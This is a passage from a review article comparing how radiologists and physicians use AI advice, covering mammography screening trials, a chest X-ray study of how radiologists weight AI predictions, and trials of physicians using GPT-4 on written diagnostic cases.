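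Before adjustment, the recall rate was 16% higher in the AI-supported group; after adjustment with the same model, it was 2.5% lower. An estimate that depends this much on the analysis is less secure than one from a randomised trial, though it did pass several checks. Adding the women's age, breast density and screening history to the model left the 17.6% unchanged, and a placebo analysis, which should have found no effect, found almost none (0.8%). But the model does not account for how suspicious each untagged examination was. In the raw data, 3.7% of these examinations crossed the safety net's threshold in the AI-supported group and 3.3% in the control group, so radiologists using AI may have had slightly more cancers to find.

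The higher detection rate also does not show that patients benefited. About 60% of the additional cancers (one per 1,000 women) were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and that in some women would never cause harm. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 7.8%, but the confidence interval included zero.

### Flags that only the AI raised

In PRAIM, a single radiologist accepted or rejected each alert. Elsewhere, the AI's flags go straight to a panel. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. The radiologists read the mammograms without seeing each other's verdicts or the AI's. If any of the three flagged an examination,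 two radiologists discussed it while viewing the AI's score and outlines.

In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues later compared how the panels treated flags from different sources. The panels recalled 86 of the 1,886 women whom only the AI had flagged (4.6%), and 263 of the 1,858 whom only one radiologist had flagged (14.2%). Among the recalled women, 22% of those flagged by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by a radiologist. For invasive cancers alone, the figures were 13% and about 3%, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

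The panels were three times as likely to recall a woman when only a radiologist had flagged her as when only the AI had, although in both groups the other two readers had found nothing suspicious. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that the panels leaned towards dismissing the AI's flags because they knew that two radiologists had found nothing. Two normal readings are real evidence against cancer, but the panels seem to have given them less weight when one of the two came from the AI.

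The panels probably did demand stronger evidence behind an AI flag, but the averages can't prove it. Suppose that the AI's flags were nearly all either plainly harmless or plainly alarming, while the radiologists' flags were mostly borderline. A panel that applied one standard to both would then recall few of the women flagged by the AI and find cancer in many of them, just as happened in Stockholm. The better test is how many cancers later appeared among the 1,800 women whose AI flags the panels dismissed. The investigators planned to count them once enough time had passed, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*

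Two more programmes tried a similar arrangement. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, report on 10,889 women screened by Britain's National Health Service (NHS) in and around Aberdeen. Two or three senior readers reviewed every examination that the AI flagged after the ordinary readers had decided against recall. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, sent the examinations flagged by the AI to the consensus meeting of a German screening unit that examined 15,356 women.

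| Programme | AI flags reviewed | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalls | Cancers per 100 flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany, 12 sites (PRAIM) | 2,233 | 541 | 204 | 38 | 9.1 |
| Stockholm | 1,886 | 86 | 19 | 22 | 1.0 |
| Aberdeen | 1,345 | 55 | 11 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Germany, one screening unit | 861 | 149 | 10 | 7 | 1.2 |

PRAIM's alerts were right more often, at least partly because the AI raised far fewer of them. They also required only one radiologist to have called the examination normal. In Stockholm and the smaller German programme, both radiologists had called it normal, and in Aberdeen the ordinary readers had decided against recall, sometimes after a third reader settled a disagreement. The panels in those three programmes recalled between 4% and 17% of the flagged women, but each programme found about one cancer per 100 flags. The German panel's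 additional recalls apparently found few extra cancers, which hints that the stricter panels weren't dismissing many cancers that further tests would have found. The evidence is weak because each programme found only 10 to 19 cancers through these flags, and the programmes used different AI systems and thresholds.

De Vries and colleagues also recorded why the Aberdeen panels dismissed 1,290 flags. In 54%, the mammograms showed no notable change from earlier ones, which the AI did not take into account. In another 30%, the marked area looked benign, and in 7% the AI had marked calcium in a blood vessel. Comparison with earlier images is a clear example of context that can justify giving accurate advice little weight. The panels needed no more than 30 seconds for most of the flags. De Vries and colleagues published before they had the three years of follow-up that would show how many of these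 dismissals were mistakes.

### Correct flags that panels overruled in London

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) started with known cancers, as the Chicago study did, so the researchers could count the correct flags that panels dismissed. The mammograms came from 45,602 women at two NHS centres in London, most of them screened in 2016, with 39 months of follow-up. The researchers kept the first reader's verdict and replaced the second reader's with a Google AI's. Where the centre's rules required arbitration, a panel of two readers, drawn from a group of 22, could see the AI's outlines and made the final decision. These decisions did not affect the women's care.

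The pairs overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or developed it during the follow-up. The original screening had found the cancer in 13 of them. Another 28 had interval cancers, which are found between screenings after a normal result, and the next screening, about three years later, found the cancer in the other 52.

The AI had flagged about 105 of the women with interval or next-round cancers, a little over a quarter, so the pairs rejected roughly three-quarters of its correct flags. The AI had an advantage on these cancers. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI had between them flagged 32% of the interval cancers, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures fell to 9% and 6%.

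When the pairs arbitrated between two human readers, they still dropped about 60% of the interval and next-round cancers that at least one reader had flagged, compared with about 75% when the AI was the second reader. Much of the loss therefore occurred because these cancers are hard to recognise, whether a person or the AI flags them. Distrust of the AI may explain some of the difference. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options, and 12 thought it flagged calcifications too readily.

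Some of the 93 decisions were not errors of judgement. Experts had recorded where the cancer was in 84 of the women, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place, so a reader who saw no cancer at the marked spot was right about that spot. In 24 women, the AI had marked only the cancer. In another 20, it had also marked other areas, which may have distracted the readers or made its advice look less credible.

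The pairs also correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 women without cancer, so about 1 in 26 of the women they overruled it on had cancer or developed it within 39 months. Recalling all of these women would have had a far lower yield than the recalls the pairs allowed, about 1 in 5 of which were for a woman with cancer. But 1 in 26 is slightly better than the yield the Stockholm panels accepted when one radiologist alone had flagged a woman. Whether recall would have been worthwhile depends on how the harm of 25 false alarms compares with that of one missed cancer, and on whether further tests at the time would have found a cancer that was diagnosed only years later.

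Replacing the second reader with the AI made little difference to accuracy. The readers and the AI together caught 49.2% of all the cancers, including those that surfaced years later, while two human readers caught 48.0%. Specificity was 96.8% with the AI and 96.5% with two human readers. Warren and colleagues estimate that the AI would have cut total reading time by about 40%, even though more cases needed arbitration. But the arbitrating pairs removed nearly all of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early.

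### Interval cancers in the MASAI trial

Assisted reading may still help patients even if radiologists dismiss some correct flags. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading. The AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read an examination, and the AI marked suspicious findings. The radiologists could disregard these marks and, judging by the other programmes, probably disregarded some correct ones.

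The final results appeared in The Lancet in January 2026. Over two years, interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI-supported group (82 of 53,043 women) than in the control group (93 of 52,872), according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The AI-supported group had 43 interval cancers of aggressive subtypes, compared with 59 in the control group. Radiologists found 338 cancers at screening with AI support and 262 without it, and false positive rates were similar (1.5% and 1.4%).

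A difference of 11 interval cancers could easily be due to chance. *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, in The ASCO Post, reports that the trial found AI-supported screening non-inferior, meaning no worse by more than a margin set in advance. Because AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, even an equal result would have been a gain.

Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared over the next two years. Some of the other 65 would presumably have been found at the next screening or later, and some might never have caused harm. Kristina Lång of Lund University, who led the trial, says results from future screening rounds will help show the long-term benefits and risks.

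MASAI can't separate the effect of the AI's marks from the effect of using AI to decide how many radiologists read each examination. Like PRAIM, it had no AI-alone arm, so it can't show whether the women would have done better still if radiologists had followed the AI more often. Screening trials rarely include such an arm because it would mean recalling or reassuring women without a doctor's judgement.

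The studies that come closest to testing the AI alone still had a human panel review the cases it flagged. In Stockholm, Dembrower and colleagues calculated that with the AI as the only initial reader, the panels would have found 246 cancers from 861 recalls, compared with 250 cancers from 1,629 recalls with two radiologists. In the study by Lehnen and colleagues, the corresponding counts were 102 cancers with the AI and 105 with two radiologists. Neither study could credit the AI with a cancer that it flagged but the panel dismissed, so both may underestimate what the AI could detect.

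Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, avoided this problem by comparing the Google system's results directly with the women's known outcomes. At the same two London centres, the AI alone flagged 61% of the women who had or later developed cancer, compared with the 49% that remained after arbitration in the experiment by Warren and colleagues. But the AI alone would also have recalled more women, 6.5% across the five centres in the study, compared with 3.9% after arbitration in London. It therefore found more cancers by recalling more women, which doesn't show that it was more accurate. Some cancers also counted as found although the AI had not located them, since it had marked the right spot in only 58% of the interval cancers that it flagged.

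## How radiologists updated their beliefs on chest X-rays

The screening studies recorded whether radiologists accepted an alert, but not how likely they thought cancer was before and after seeing it. Agarwal and colleagues collected probability estimates from 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays of 324 Stanford patients with and without an AI's predictions. The researchers could then compare how far the radiologists moved towards the AI's predictions with how far its record justified moving. On average, the radiologists moved towards the predictions, but their answers became no more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues first posted these findings in July 2023 and posted a revised version in August 2026.

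### What the radiologists saw

The AI was CheXpert, which Stanford researchers published in 2019 after training it on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image and gives probabilities for a list of findings, such as fluid around the lungs.

The radiologists always saw the X-ray and, depending on the experimental condition, the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history contained vital signs, laboratory results and a note from the treating doctor, which could be as short as "trauma". For each finding, the radiologists used a slider to estimate the probability that the patient had it and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (pale areas where something other than air fills the lung) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (something wrong with the heart or the tissue between the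 lungs).

Participants had reason to take the AI seriously. Before starting, they read a summary of research in which it performed at or near expert level, looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions, and passed a comprehension test. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate.

To decide which patients had each finding, Agarwal and colleagues asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience, to read all 324 cases with the patient's history but without the AI. A patient counted as having a finding if the specialists' average estimate of its probability was above 50%. By this standard, about 15% of the cases were positive for the two main findings.

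Most participants worked for teleradiology companies, which read images remotely for American hospitals. No patient's care depended on their answers, so they might have been less careful than usual. But when they had the patient's history and no AI, they disagreed with the panel on 19.4% of diagnoses, the same rate as the radiologists who had originally reported on these patients.

### Three designs

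Radiologists differ so much in skill that comparing one group with AI to another without it would have required a very large sample, and each reading cost between $7.50 and $13. Agarwal and colleagues instead had every participant work both with and without the AI, in one of three designs:

- **Different patients.** Each of 159 radiologists read 60 patients, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient twice. Memory could not affect the results, but this design can't show how a radiologist who saw the AI's prediction would have judged the same patient without it.
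- **Same patients, weeks apart.** At VinMec, a Vietnamese healthcare system, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart. This gives the missing comparison, provided that the radiologists forgot the AI's predictions between sessions. They apparently did, since a prediction from an earlier session did not pull their later answers towards it.
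- **Without the AI, then with it.** Another 35 radiologists read 50 patients first without the AI and then again with it. Their unassisted answers could not reflect a remembered prediction, because they had not yet seen one. On the other hand, a second look at an X-ray might change an answer even without AI.

Agarwal and colleagues found no sign in the first two designs that the order of the readings affected accuracy, although radiologists got faster as they got used to the software. They pooled all three designs to measure the effect of assistance. To study how individual radiologists changed their minds, they used only the two designs in which the same radiologist read the same patient's X-rays with and without assistance.

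### Accurate advice, but no better answers

The AI alone had an AUC of 0.85 and ranked patients better than 78% of the radiologists did. Statistically combining the AI's prediction with the unassisted radiologist's answer raised the AUC to 0.88. The AI's prediction therefore deserved a lot of weight in this setting, but the radiologists' answers still added information.

Their average answers changed as follows. Distances from the panel's verdict are in percentage points. The verdict counts as 0% or 100%, so a radiologist who estimates a 30% chance of a finding that the panel judged absent is 30 points off.

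| | X-ray only | Change with AI | Change with history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from the AI's prediction | 21.2 | −4.0 | −0.1 |
| Distance from the panel's verdict | 22.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Time per patient, in seconds | 154 | +6 | +8 |

Agarwal and colleagues found that seeing the AI's predictions reduced the distance between the radiologists' assessments and the AI's by 18.3%, so the radiologists did not ignore it. Yet they did not come measurably closer to the panel's verdict, since the change of 0.3 points was well within the margin of error. Access to the clinical history did help, reducing the error by 4.0%. The AI's effect looks slightly better across all 15 findings for which it made predictions. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reports that radiologists agreed with the panel on 90.1% of these diagnoses without the AI and 90.6% with it.

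All these figures treat the panel's answer as correct, but all five specialists can be wrong about the same case. Many findings have no better standard. For example, only imaging, surgery or an autopsy can show that a heart is enlarged, and doctors order further tests mainly for patients they already suspect of being ill. Agarwal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with other standards. They lowered the panel's cut-off from 50% to 30%, used its average probability without a cut-off, kept only the 73% of cases on which its answer was clear, and replaced the panel with the average answer of the other participants.

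The AI's lead over the radiologists depends on this choice. It still beat 78% of them under the lower cut-off, but 61% on the clear cases and only 43% to 48% when other participants set the standard. That last comparison favours the radiologists because they are likely to share habits and mistakes with their peers. The share of radiologists the AI beat also varied by finding, from 42% for oedema (fluid in the lungs) to 89% for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung).

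The lack of improvement is more robust. Depending on the standard, the AI's average effect on radiologists who had only the X-ray ranged from a 0.6-point fall in error to a 1.9-point rise. But all these standards consist of radiologists' opinions, so if the AI detected disease that radiologists can't see, the detection would count as a mistake under every one. Agarwal and colleagues have no test for this possibility.

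### Help and harm that cancelled out

The average effect of nearly zero combines a benefit and a harm. When the AI's predicted probability of a finding was below 20%, radiologists who saw the prediction came closer to the panel's verdict. When the probability was in the middle of the scale, they moved further from the verdict and made more wrong treatment decisions. The AI rarely gave a probability above 80%, so the effect there is uncertain. An uncertain prediction might not help a radiologist, but seeing it shouldn't make her less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists had wrong beliefs about the AI, combined the evidence incorrectly, or both.

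The researchers also sorted cases by the radiologist's unassisted answer. The AI's predictions improved the answers of radiologists who had been unsure and worsened the answers of those who had been confident that the patient didn't have the finding. This is weaker evidence, because chance alone can produce such a pattern. Suppose a radiologist would normally give a healthy patient a 10% chance of having the finding but happens to say 2%. Her next answer will probably be closer to 10% whether or not she sees the AI's prediction, so if she does see it, the AI will appear to have made her worse.

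Chance variation of this kind is large enough to matter in these data. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 of the radiologists across 15 findings. They found no significant relationship between the size of a radiologist's errors without the AI and her gain from using it when they measured the two on separate sets of patients. When they measured both on the same patients, the radiologists with the largest errors had seemed to gain most. Sorting by the AI's prediction avoids the problem, because the prediction for a given X-ray is always the same.

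When the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, it did better alone than radiologists did with its advice, even though the advice helped them. When its prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, and they did best without seeing the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues therefore conclude that few cases should go to a radiologist with AI assistance, unless radiologists can learn to use that assistance better.

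The AI was old and wasn't given the patients' histories, but the missing histories don't seem to explain the result. The AI was no more useful to radiologists who had only the X-ray than to those who also had the history. If the missing histories were the problem, it should have helped the first group more, because they had no information about the patient that the AI lacked.

The AI's age is a harder objection to dismiss, because Agarwal and colleagues tested no other model. They describe CheXpert as similar to later commercial products and leave open whether their findings apply to generative AI. Yu and colleagues found that when the AI was within 20 points of the panel's average probability, seeing its prediction reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, which was very rare, their error rose by about 17 points. A newer AI that made fewer large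 errors would therefore probably have helped more. It would also have deserved more weight, so radiologists would have lost more accuracy by discounting its advice.

The direction of the AI's errors also mattered. Radiologists became less accurate by an average of 2.9 points when the AI's probability was 20 to 40 points too high, but more accurate by 2.7 points when it was 20 to 40 points too low. The low predictions may have helped by pulling down radiologists' estimates, which tended to be too high. Averaged over all conditions, radiologists gave the two main findings a probability of 23%, although the panel found them in only about 15% of cases. Yu and colleagues warn that several factors vary together here, so this explanation is only plausible.

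### The updating model, term by term

To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted the equation from the first section to 11,420 pairs of answers. Each pair came from one radiologist who judged the same finding in the same patient with and without the AI:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(doctor's own odds)

The radiologist's answer with the AI gives the final odds, and her answer without it gives her own odds. As before, the correct weights are b = 1 for the AI's evidence and d = 1 for her own.

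A radiologist may form a slightly different impression of the same X-ray a month later, so the odds she gave without AI help are a noisy measure of what she thought when she saw the AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues corrected for this noise by using other radiologists' answers about the same patient, which depend on the same X-ray but not on her momentary lapses.

The researchers had to estimate the AI's likelihood ratio from the cases, since it is not on any slider either. One way is to take all patients and calculate how much the AI's reading changes the odds of disease. The other is to do the same calculation only among patients whom the radiologist had assessed similarly on her own. The second calculation is correct, and a radiologist who uses the first commits signal dependence neglect.

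Few patients share the same combination of answers, so Agarwal and colleagues used a machine-learning method to estimate the chance of disease for each. They then tested which version of the likelihood ratio best explained the radiologists' final answers. One version, which allowed for overlap, had two forms. The first used only the finding in question, and the second also used the patient's other findings.

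| How the radiologist treats the AI's evidence | b | d | Misfit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As independent of her own | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| Allows for overlap on this finding | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
| Allows for overlap on all findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

Misfit measures how far the data depart from what the model requires. The version in which radiologists treat the AI's evidence as independent fits far better than the other two, which statistical tests reject. In all three, b is well below d, so the radiologists also showed automation neglect. Agarwal and colleagues had not registered this comparison in advance, but they got similar weights when they included all the findings with AI predictions (0.26 and 1.07) and when they looked only at whether radiologists considered the X-ray abnormal (0.24 and 0.89).

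The estimates can be applied to the doctor from the first section, who put the chance of disease at 20% before she saw an AI reading with a likelihood ratio of 12. Her own odds were 0.25:

final odds = 12^0.26 × 0.25^0.88 ≈ 1.91 × 0.30 ≈ 0.56

This is a probability of about 36%, whereas full weights would give 75%. With the likelihood ratio raised to the power 0.26, evidence that should multiply the odds by 12 multiplies them by less than 2. A few points of her increase come from the d of 0.88, which pulls her own estimate towards even odds and would take her from 20% to 23% even if the AI's reading contained no information.

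Stopping at 36% need not harm the patient. The radiologists' recommendations imply that the typical participant considered a false alarm about half as bad as a miss, so she would recommend treatment or follow-up at any probability above about 33%, whether 36% or 75%.

### Why underweighting is the safer mistake

As the first section showed, the AI can't make a doctor's decision worse if her only mistake is to underweight it. The proof requires d to be exactly 1. Agarwal and colleagues treat their estimate of 0.88 as close enough, but a d below 1 can cause mistakes by itself. For example, a doctor who orders a follow-up when the risk is above 33% might put a patient's risk at 32%, then see an AI reading that contains no information. With d at 0.88, she moves to 34% and orders the follow-up, although she has learned nothing new. Such errors are small and affect only patients near the threshold,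 so they can't account for much of the harm in the experiment.

Signal dependence neglect can cause larger errors, but the estimated weights show how much automation neglect offsets them. Suppose 30% of patients have a finding, and the doctor and the AI both put the chance at 70% because of the same shadow on the lung. The right answer is still 70%. A doctor who counts the shadow twice at full weight multiplies her odds of 7/3 by a likelihood ratio of about 5.4 and arrives at about 93%. With the estimated weights of 0.26 on the AI's evidence and 0.88 on her own odds, she arrives at about 77%, which is 7 points too high instead of 23.

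Neglecting the overlap can also move a doctor's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose she again estimates a 70% chance of disease, but the AI, looking at the same shadow, estimates only 40%. On its own, 40% is mild evidence of disease because it is above the 30% base rate. A doctor who treats it as independent and gives it full weight raises her estimate to 78%. But if she knows that an AI looking at such a shadow would usually give a higher figure, its 40% is a reason for doubt. If the AI reads these shadows better than she does and her reading adds nothing to the AI's, she should lower her estimate to 40%.

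The same mistake may explain why uncertain predictions did harm. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it raised their estimates on average, although correctly combining it with their own reading would have lowered them. A prediction of 30% is twice the 15% base rate, and a radiologist who considers it in isolation will take it as a sign of disease. Of the models that Agarwal and colleagues compared on this point, only the one with signal dependence neglect reproduced the rise. The models with correct updating and with automation neglect alone predicted a fall.

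They also divided the readings by what would happen if a radiologist treated the AI's evidence as independent and gave it full weight. Here negative numbers mean that answers came closer to the panel's verdict, again in percentage points:

| Effect of treating the AI's evidence as independent | Share of readings | Actual change with AI | Change with the fitted model | Change with correct updating |
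| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 | −1.8 | −20.8 |
| Right direction, further than warranted | 52.4% | +3.2 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 | +2.3 | −8.5 |
| Weighted average | 100% | +0.2 | +0.1 | −7.7 |

The AI helped in a quarter of the readings and hurt in the rest, and the weighted average change is almost zero. The fitted model predicts the correct direction of change in each row but greatly understates the size. It accounts for less than a fifth of the improvement in the top row, so radiologists must have been doing something there that the model doesn't capture. Chance may also have exaggerated the actual changes, because the sorting depends partly on the radiologists' unassisted answers.

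According to the last column, correct updating would have reduced the radiologists' error by 7.7 points, about a third of the total. Part of that gain comes from correcting the radiologists' own probabilities, which were badly calibrated. This correction alone reduces the error in the X-ray-only condition from 22.6 points to 18.7, so the loss from misusing the AI may be closer to half of the 7.7 points.

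### How much neglect there really was

Poor calibration also makes the size of automation neglect uncertain. The main estimates use each radiologist's unassisted answer without correction. If she said 40%, the equation uses odds of 0.67, even if only 20% of the patients she rated at 40% had the finding. In the theory behind the equation, however, the doctor's odds are the true odds of disease given what she saw.

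Agarwal and colleagues repeated the estimation with recalibrated answers and found a b of 0.60 and a d of 0.64. They describe their results as robust to the change, and b does remain below d, but the gap has almost disappeared. These radiologists now seem to give too little weight to both the AI's evidence and their own, without favouring their own much. For a doctor whose own evidence really justified 20%, a likelihood ratio of 12 would now lead to an answer of about 65%, not 36%.

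Neither set of estimates is clearly better. The recalibrated answers are closer to what the theory calls for, but the equation fits them much worse. Its best version has a misfit of 93, compared with 3.3 without recalibration. In that version, radiologists still treat the AI's evidence as independent. The evidence for signal dependence neglect is therefore stronger than the evidence that radiologists gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have.

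The equation may also be wrong. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 people in the United States to look at 160 photographs of faces and estimate the probability that each person was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's prediction of whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and could revise their estimates. The AI was right 76% of the time, while the participants' first estimates were on the right side of 50% only 61% of the time. The researchers fitted an equation like the one Agarwal and colleagues used and also found automation neglect, with weights of 0.51 on the AI and 0.78 on the participant's own estimate.

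But a simpler rule described these people much better. If the AI agreed with the side of 50% they were already on, they kept their estimate. If it disagreed, they moved a little over halfway to 50%. Someone who started at 10% and heard "more likely over 21" would go to about 32%. This rule explained 91% of the variation in answers that could be explained from the first estimate and the AI's recommendation, compared with 42% for the equation. The participants moved most when the AI contradicted a confident estimate, whereas the equation predicts that a nearly certain person hardly moves.

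Kovach and colleagues re-analysed the radiologists' answers and found what they call suggestive evidence of the same behaviour. When the AI's prediction was above 66% or below 33%, radiologists changed their estimates more if it contradicted a confident view than if they had started near the middle. The simple rule doesn't apply directly, because a radiologist who sees a percentage has more information than someone who only hears "over" or "under". But if radiologists do something similar, a weight of 0.26 is an average over cases in which they barely react to the AI and cases in which they react strongly.

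The experiment with faces also bears on whether people discount an AI because they don't know how good it is. Kovach and colleagues told about half of the participants how accurate the AI was overall and how often it classified people in each age group as "over 21". These participants updated in much the same way as the rest. Not knowing the AI's record was evidently not the main reason people discounted it, though the same may not hold for radiologists with a professional interest in the answer.

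### Liability, incentives and familiarity

Fear of liability could also explain why radiologists raised their estimates after an uncertain prediction. Once an AI prediction of a 40% chance of disease is on record, a radiologist who rules the disease out may worry about having to defend that decision in court. She might then raise her estimate in response to the AI but never lower it.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the simplest rule of this kind, in which the radiologist reports the higher of her own probability and the AI's. The rule doesn't fit their behavior, because when the AI confidently predicted that a finding was absent, radiologists lowered their estimates on average, which brought them closer to the panel's verdict. This result doesn't rule out a milder tendency to raise estimates more readily than lower them. The experiment also doesn't show how radiologists behave when they can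 be sued, because the cases were old and nobody could sue the participants over them.

Another possibility is that radiologists had too little reason to try hard. In the two designs that used teleradiologists, the researchers offered a random group a chance to win $120, with better odds the closer their answers came to those of an independent group of radiologists. When the AI's prediction was available, those offered the bonus moved 5.4 points towards it, compared with 3.3 points for the others. But their accuracy did not improve, and the bonus had no statistically significant effect overall.

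Yu and colleagues found that participants who had used AI tools in radiology before, about 60% of the total, did not clearly gain more from assistance than the others. Years of experience and specialisation in chest radiology didn't predict who would benefit either. The effect of assistance did vary between radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues report that 48% of them became more accurate with the AI, and Yu and colleagues found individual effects ranging from a 1.4-point reduction in error to a 1.3-point increase. For comparison, unassisted radiologists' average errors across the 15 findings ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

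The Vietnamese radiologists also had time to get used to this AI, since they worked with it in four sessions over at least six weeks. The effect of its predictions on their accuracy did not change detectably across sessions. But Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether training or longer experience would teach radiologists to use the predictions better. They say that would take different experiments or longer studies.

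## Physicians using a chatbot compared with the chatbot alone

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment saw the AI's probabilities without asking for them. A physician using a chatbot has to ask it a question first, and the answer may be a page of text with a dozen suggestions. In studies of chatbots, researchers usually give physicians written cases and grade the diagnoses and plans they write in response.

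*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported the trial that started the debate. In late 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work with or without GPT-4, the large language model (LLM) then behind the paid version of ChatGPT. Both groups could also use their normal references, such as Google and the medical site UpToDate. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

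Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

### What the 92% measures

These scores are points earned for written answers, not the share of patients diagnosed correctly. For each case, participants named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Two physicians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Each of the three diagnoses could earn up to five points, with one for plausibility, up to two for the findings for it and up to two for the findings against it. The final diagnosis and the next steps were worth up to two points each, for a maximum of 19.

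The final diagnosis made up only about a tenth of the score. Most of the points rewarded setting out the reasoning in full, which an LLM does readily but a physician who spends nine minutes on a case may not. Physicians with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of getting the final diagnosis right, but the confidence interval (0.7 to 2.8) is too wide to show whether GPT-4 helped.

When GPT-4 worked alone, the researchers wrote its prompt, refined it using established advice on prompting, and pasted in each case with its questions. The physicians had no training in prompting and could use the chatbot however they liked, so many of them may never have seen answers as good as the ones GPT-4 gave alone, which scored 92%.

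The comparison with GPT-4 alone was also exploratory. Goh and colleagues designed the trial to compare the two groups of physicians. They analysed GPT-4's own answers as a secondary question and did not correct for multiple comparisons. They ran the prompt three times on each of six cases, which gave only 18 answers. In their statistical model, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians working without it, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30 points.

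All 22 physicians whose chat transcripts survived had used GPT-4 at least once. But the trial did not trace individual suggestions from the chats into the physicians' answers, so it can't show where the benefit was lost.

### Two trials with a smaller gap

The same group found almost no difference between assisted physicians and GPT-4 alone when they tested treatment decisions instead of diagnosis. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 physicians five cases that had no single right answer, such as what to do about a lump found by chance in a patient's lung. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, those without it 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. The scores look low because the marking scheme listed every reasonable action, which is more than anyone would write down. The confidence interval for the difference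 between GPT-4 alone and the assisted physicians ran from 7 points in the physicians' favour to 9 points in GPT-4's, so the true difference could be larger than the scores suggest.

GPT-4 alone outscored unassisted physicians by 8 points here, compared with 18 in the diagnosis trial, so physicians had less to gain from using it. The marking scheme also gave credit for good answers and deducted nothing for bad ones, so a physician could copy GPT-4's suggestions into her plan without losing points. In the diagnosis trial, she could list only three diagnoses and had to leave out one of her own to add one of GPT-4's. Longer answers also tended to score higher, and adjusting for length reduced the benefit of assistance from 6.5 points to 3.7. One reviewer found severe potential harm in 7.7% of the answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those written without it.

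Sánchez's October 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, counts the 2024 study as the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning and concludes that AI assistance has not improved such reasoning. The review omits *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), which used the same six cases and 19-point scheme as the 2024 study and got a better result.

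Everett and colleagues gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 with detailed standing instructions. When a physician pasted in a case, the AI listed five possible diagnoses and seven next steps. It could also produce a table that compared its diagnoses with the physician's and criticised both. In the "AI first" group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before they wrote their answers. In the "AI second" group, 43 physicians answered using conventional resources, pasted their answers in with the case, and then revised or kept them. These initial answers served as the unassisted arm.

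| Trial | Unassisted physician | Assisted physician | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Management trial (means) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second (means) | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first (means) | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |

The last column shows how far assistance moved the physicians' scores from the unassisted level towards the AI's. It is only a rough guide because every score in the table has a wide margin of error. In their abstract, Everett and colleagues give 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be the median (89.5%), while their figures for the physicians are means.

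Both assisted groups did significantly better than physicians using conventional resources, and neither differed significantly from the AI alone. The AI-first group scored 3 points higher overall than the AI-second group, but this difference could easily be due to chance (−1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about 10 points. Counting only the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). In the AI-second group, consulting the AI improved those decisions in 52 cases, made them worse in 12 and left them unchanged in 83.

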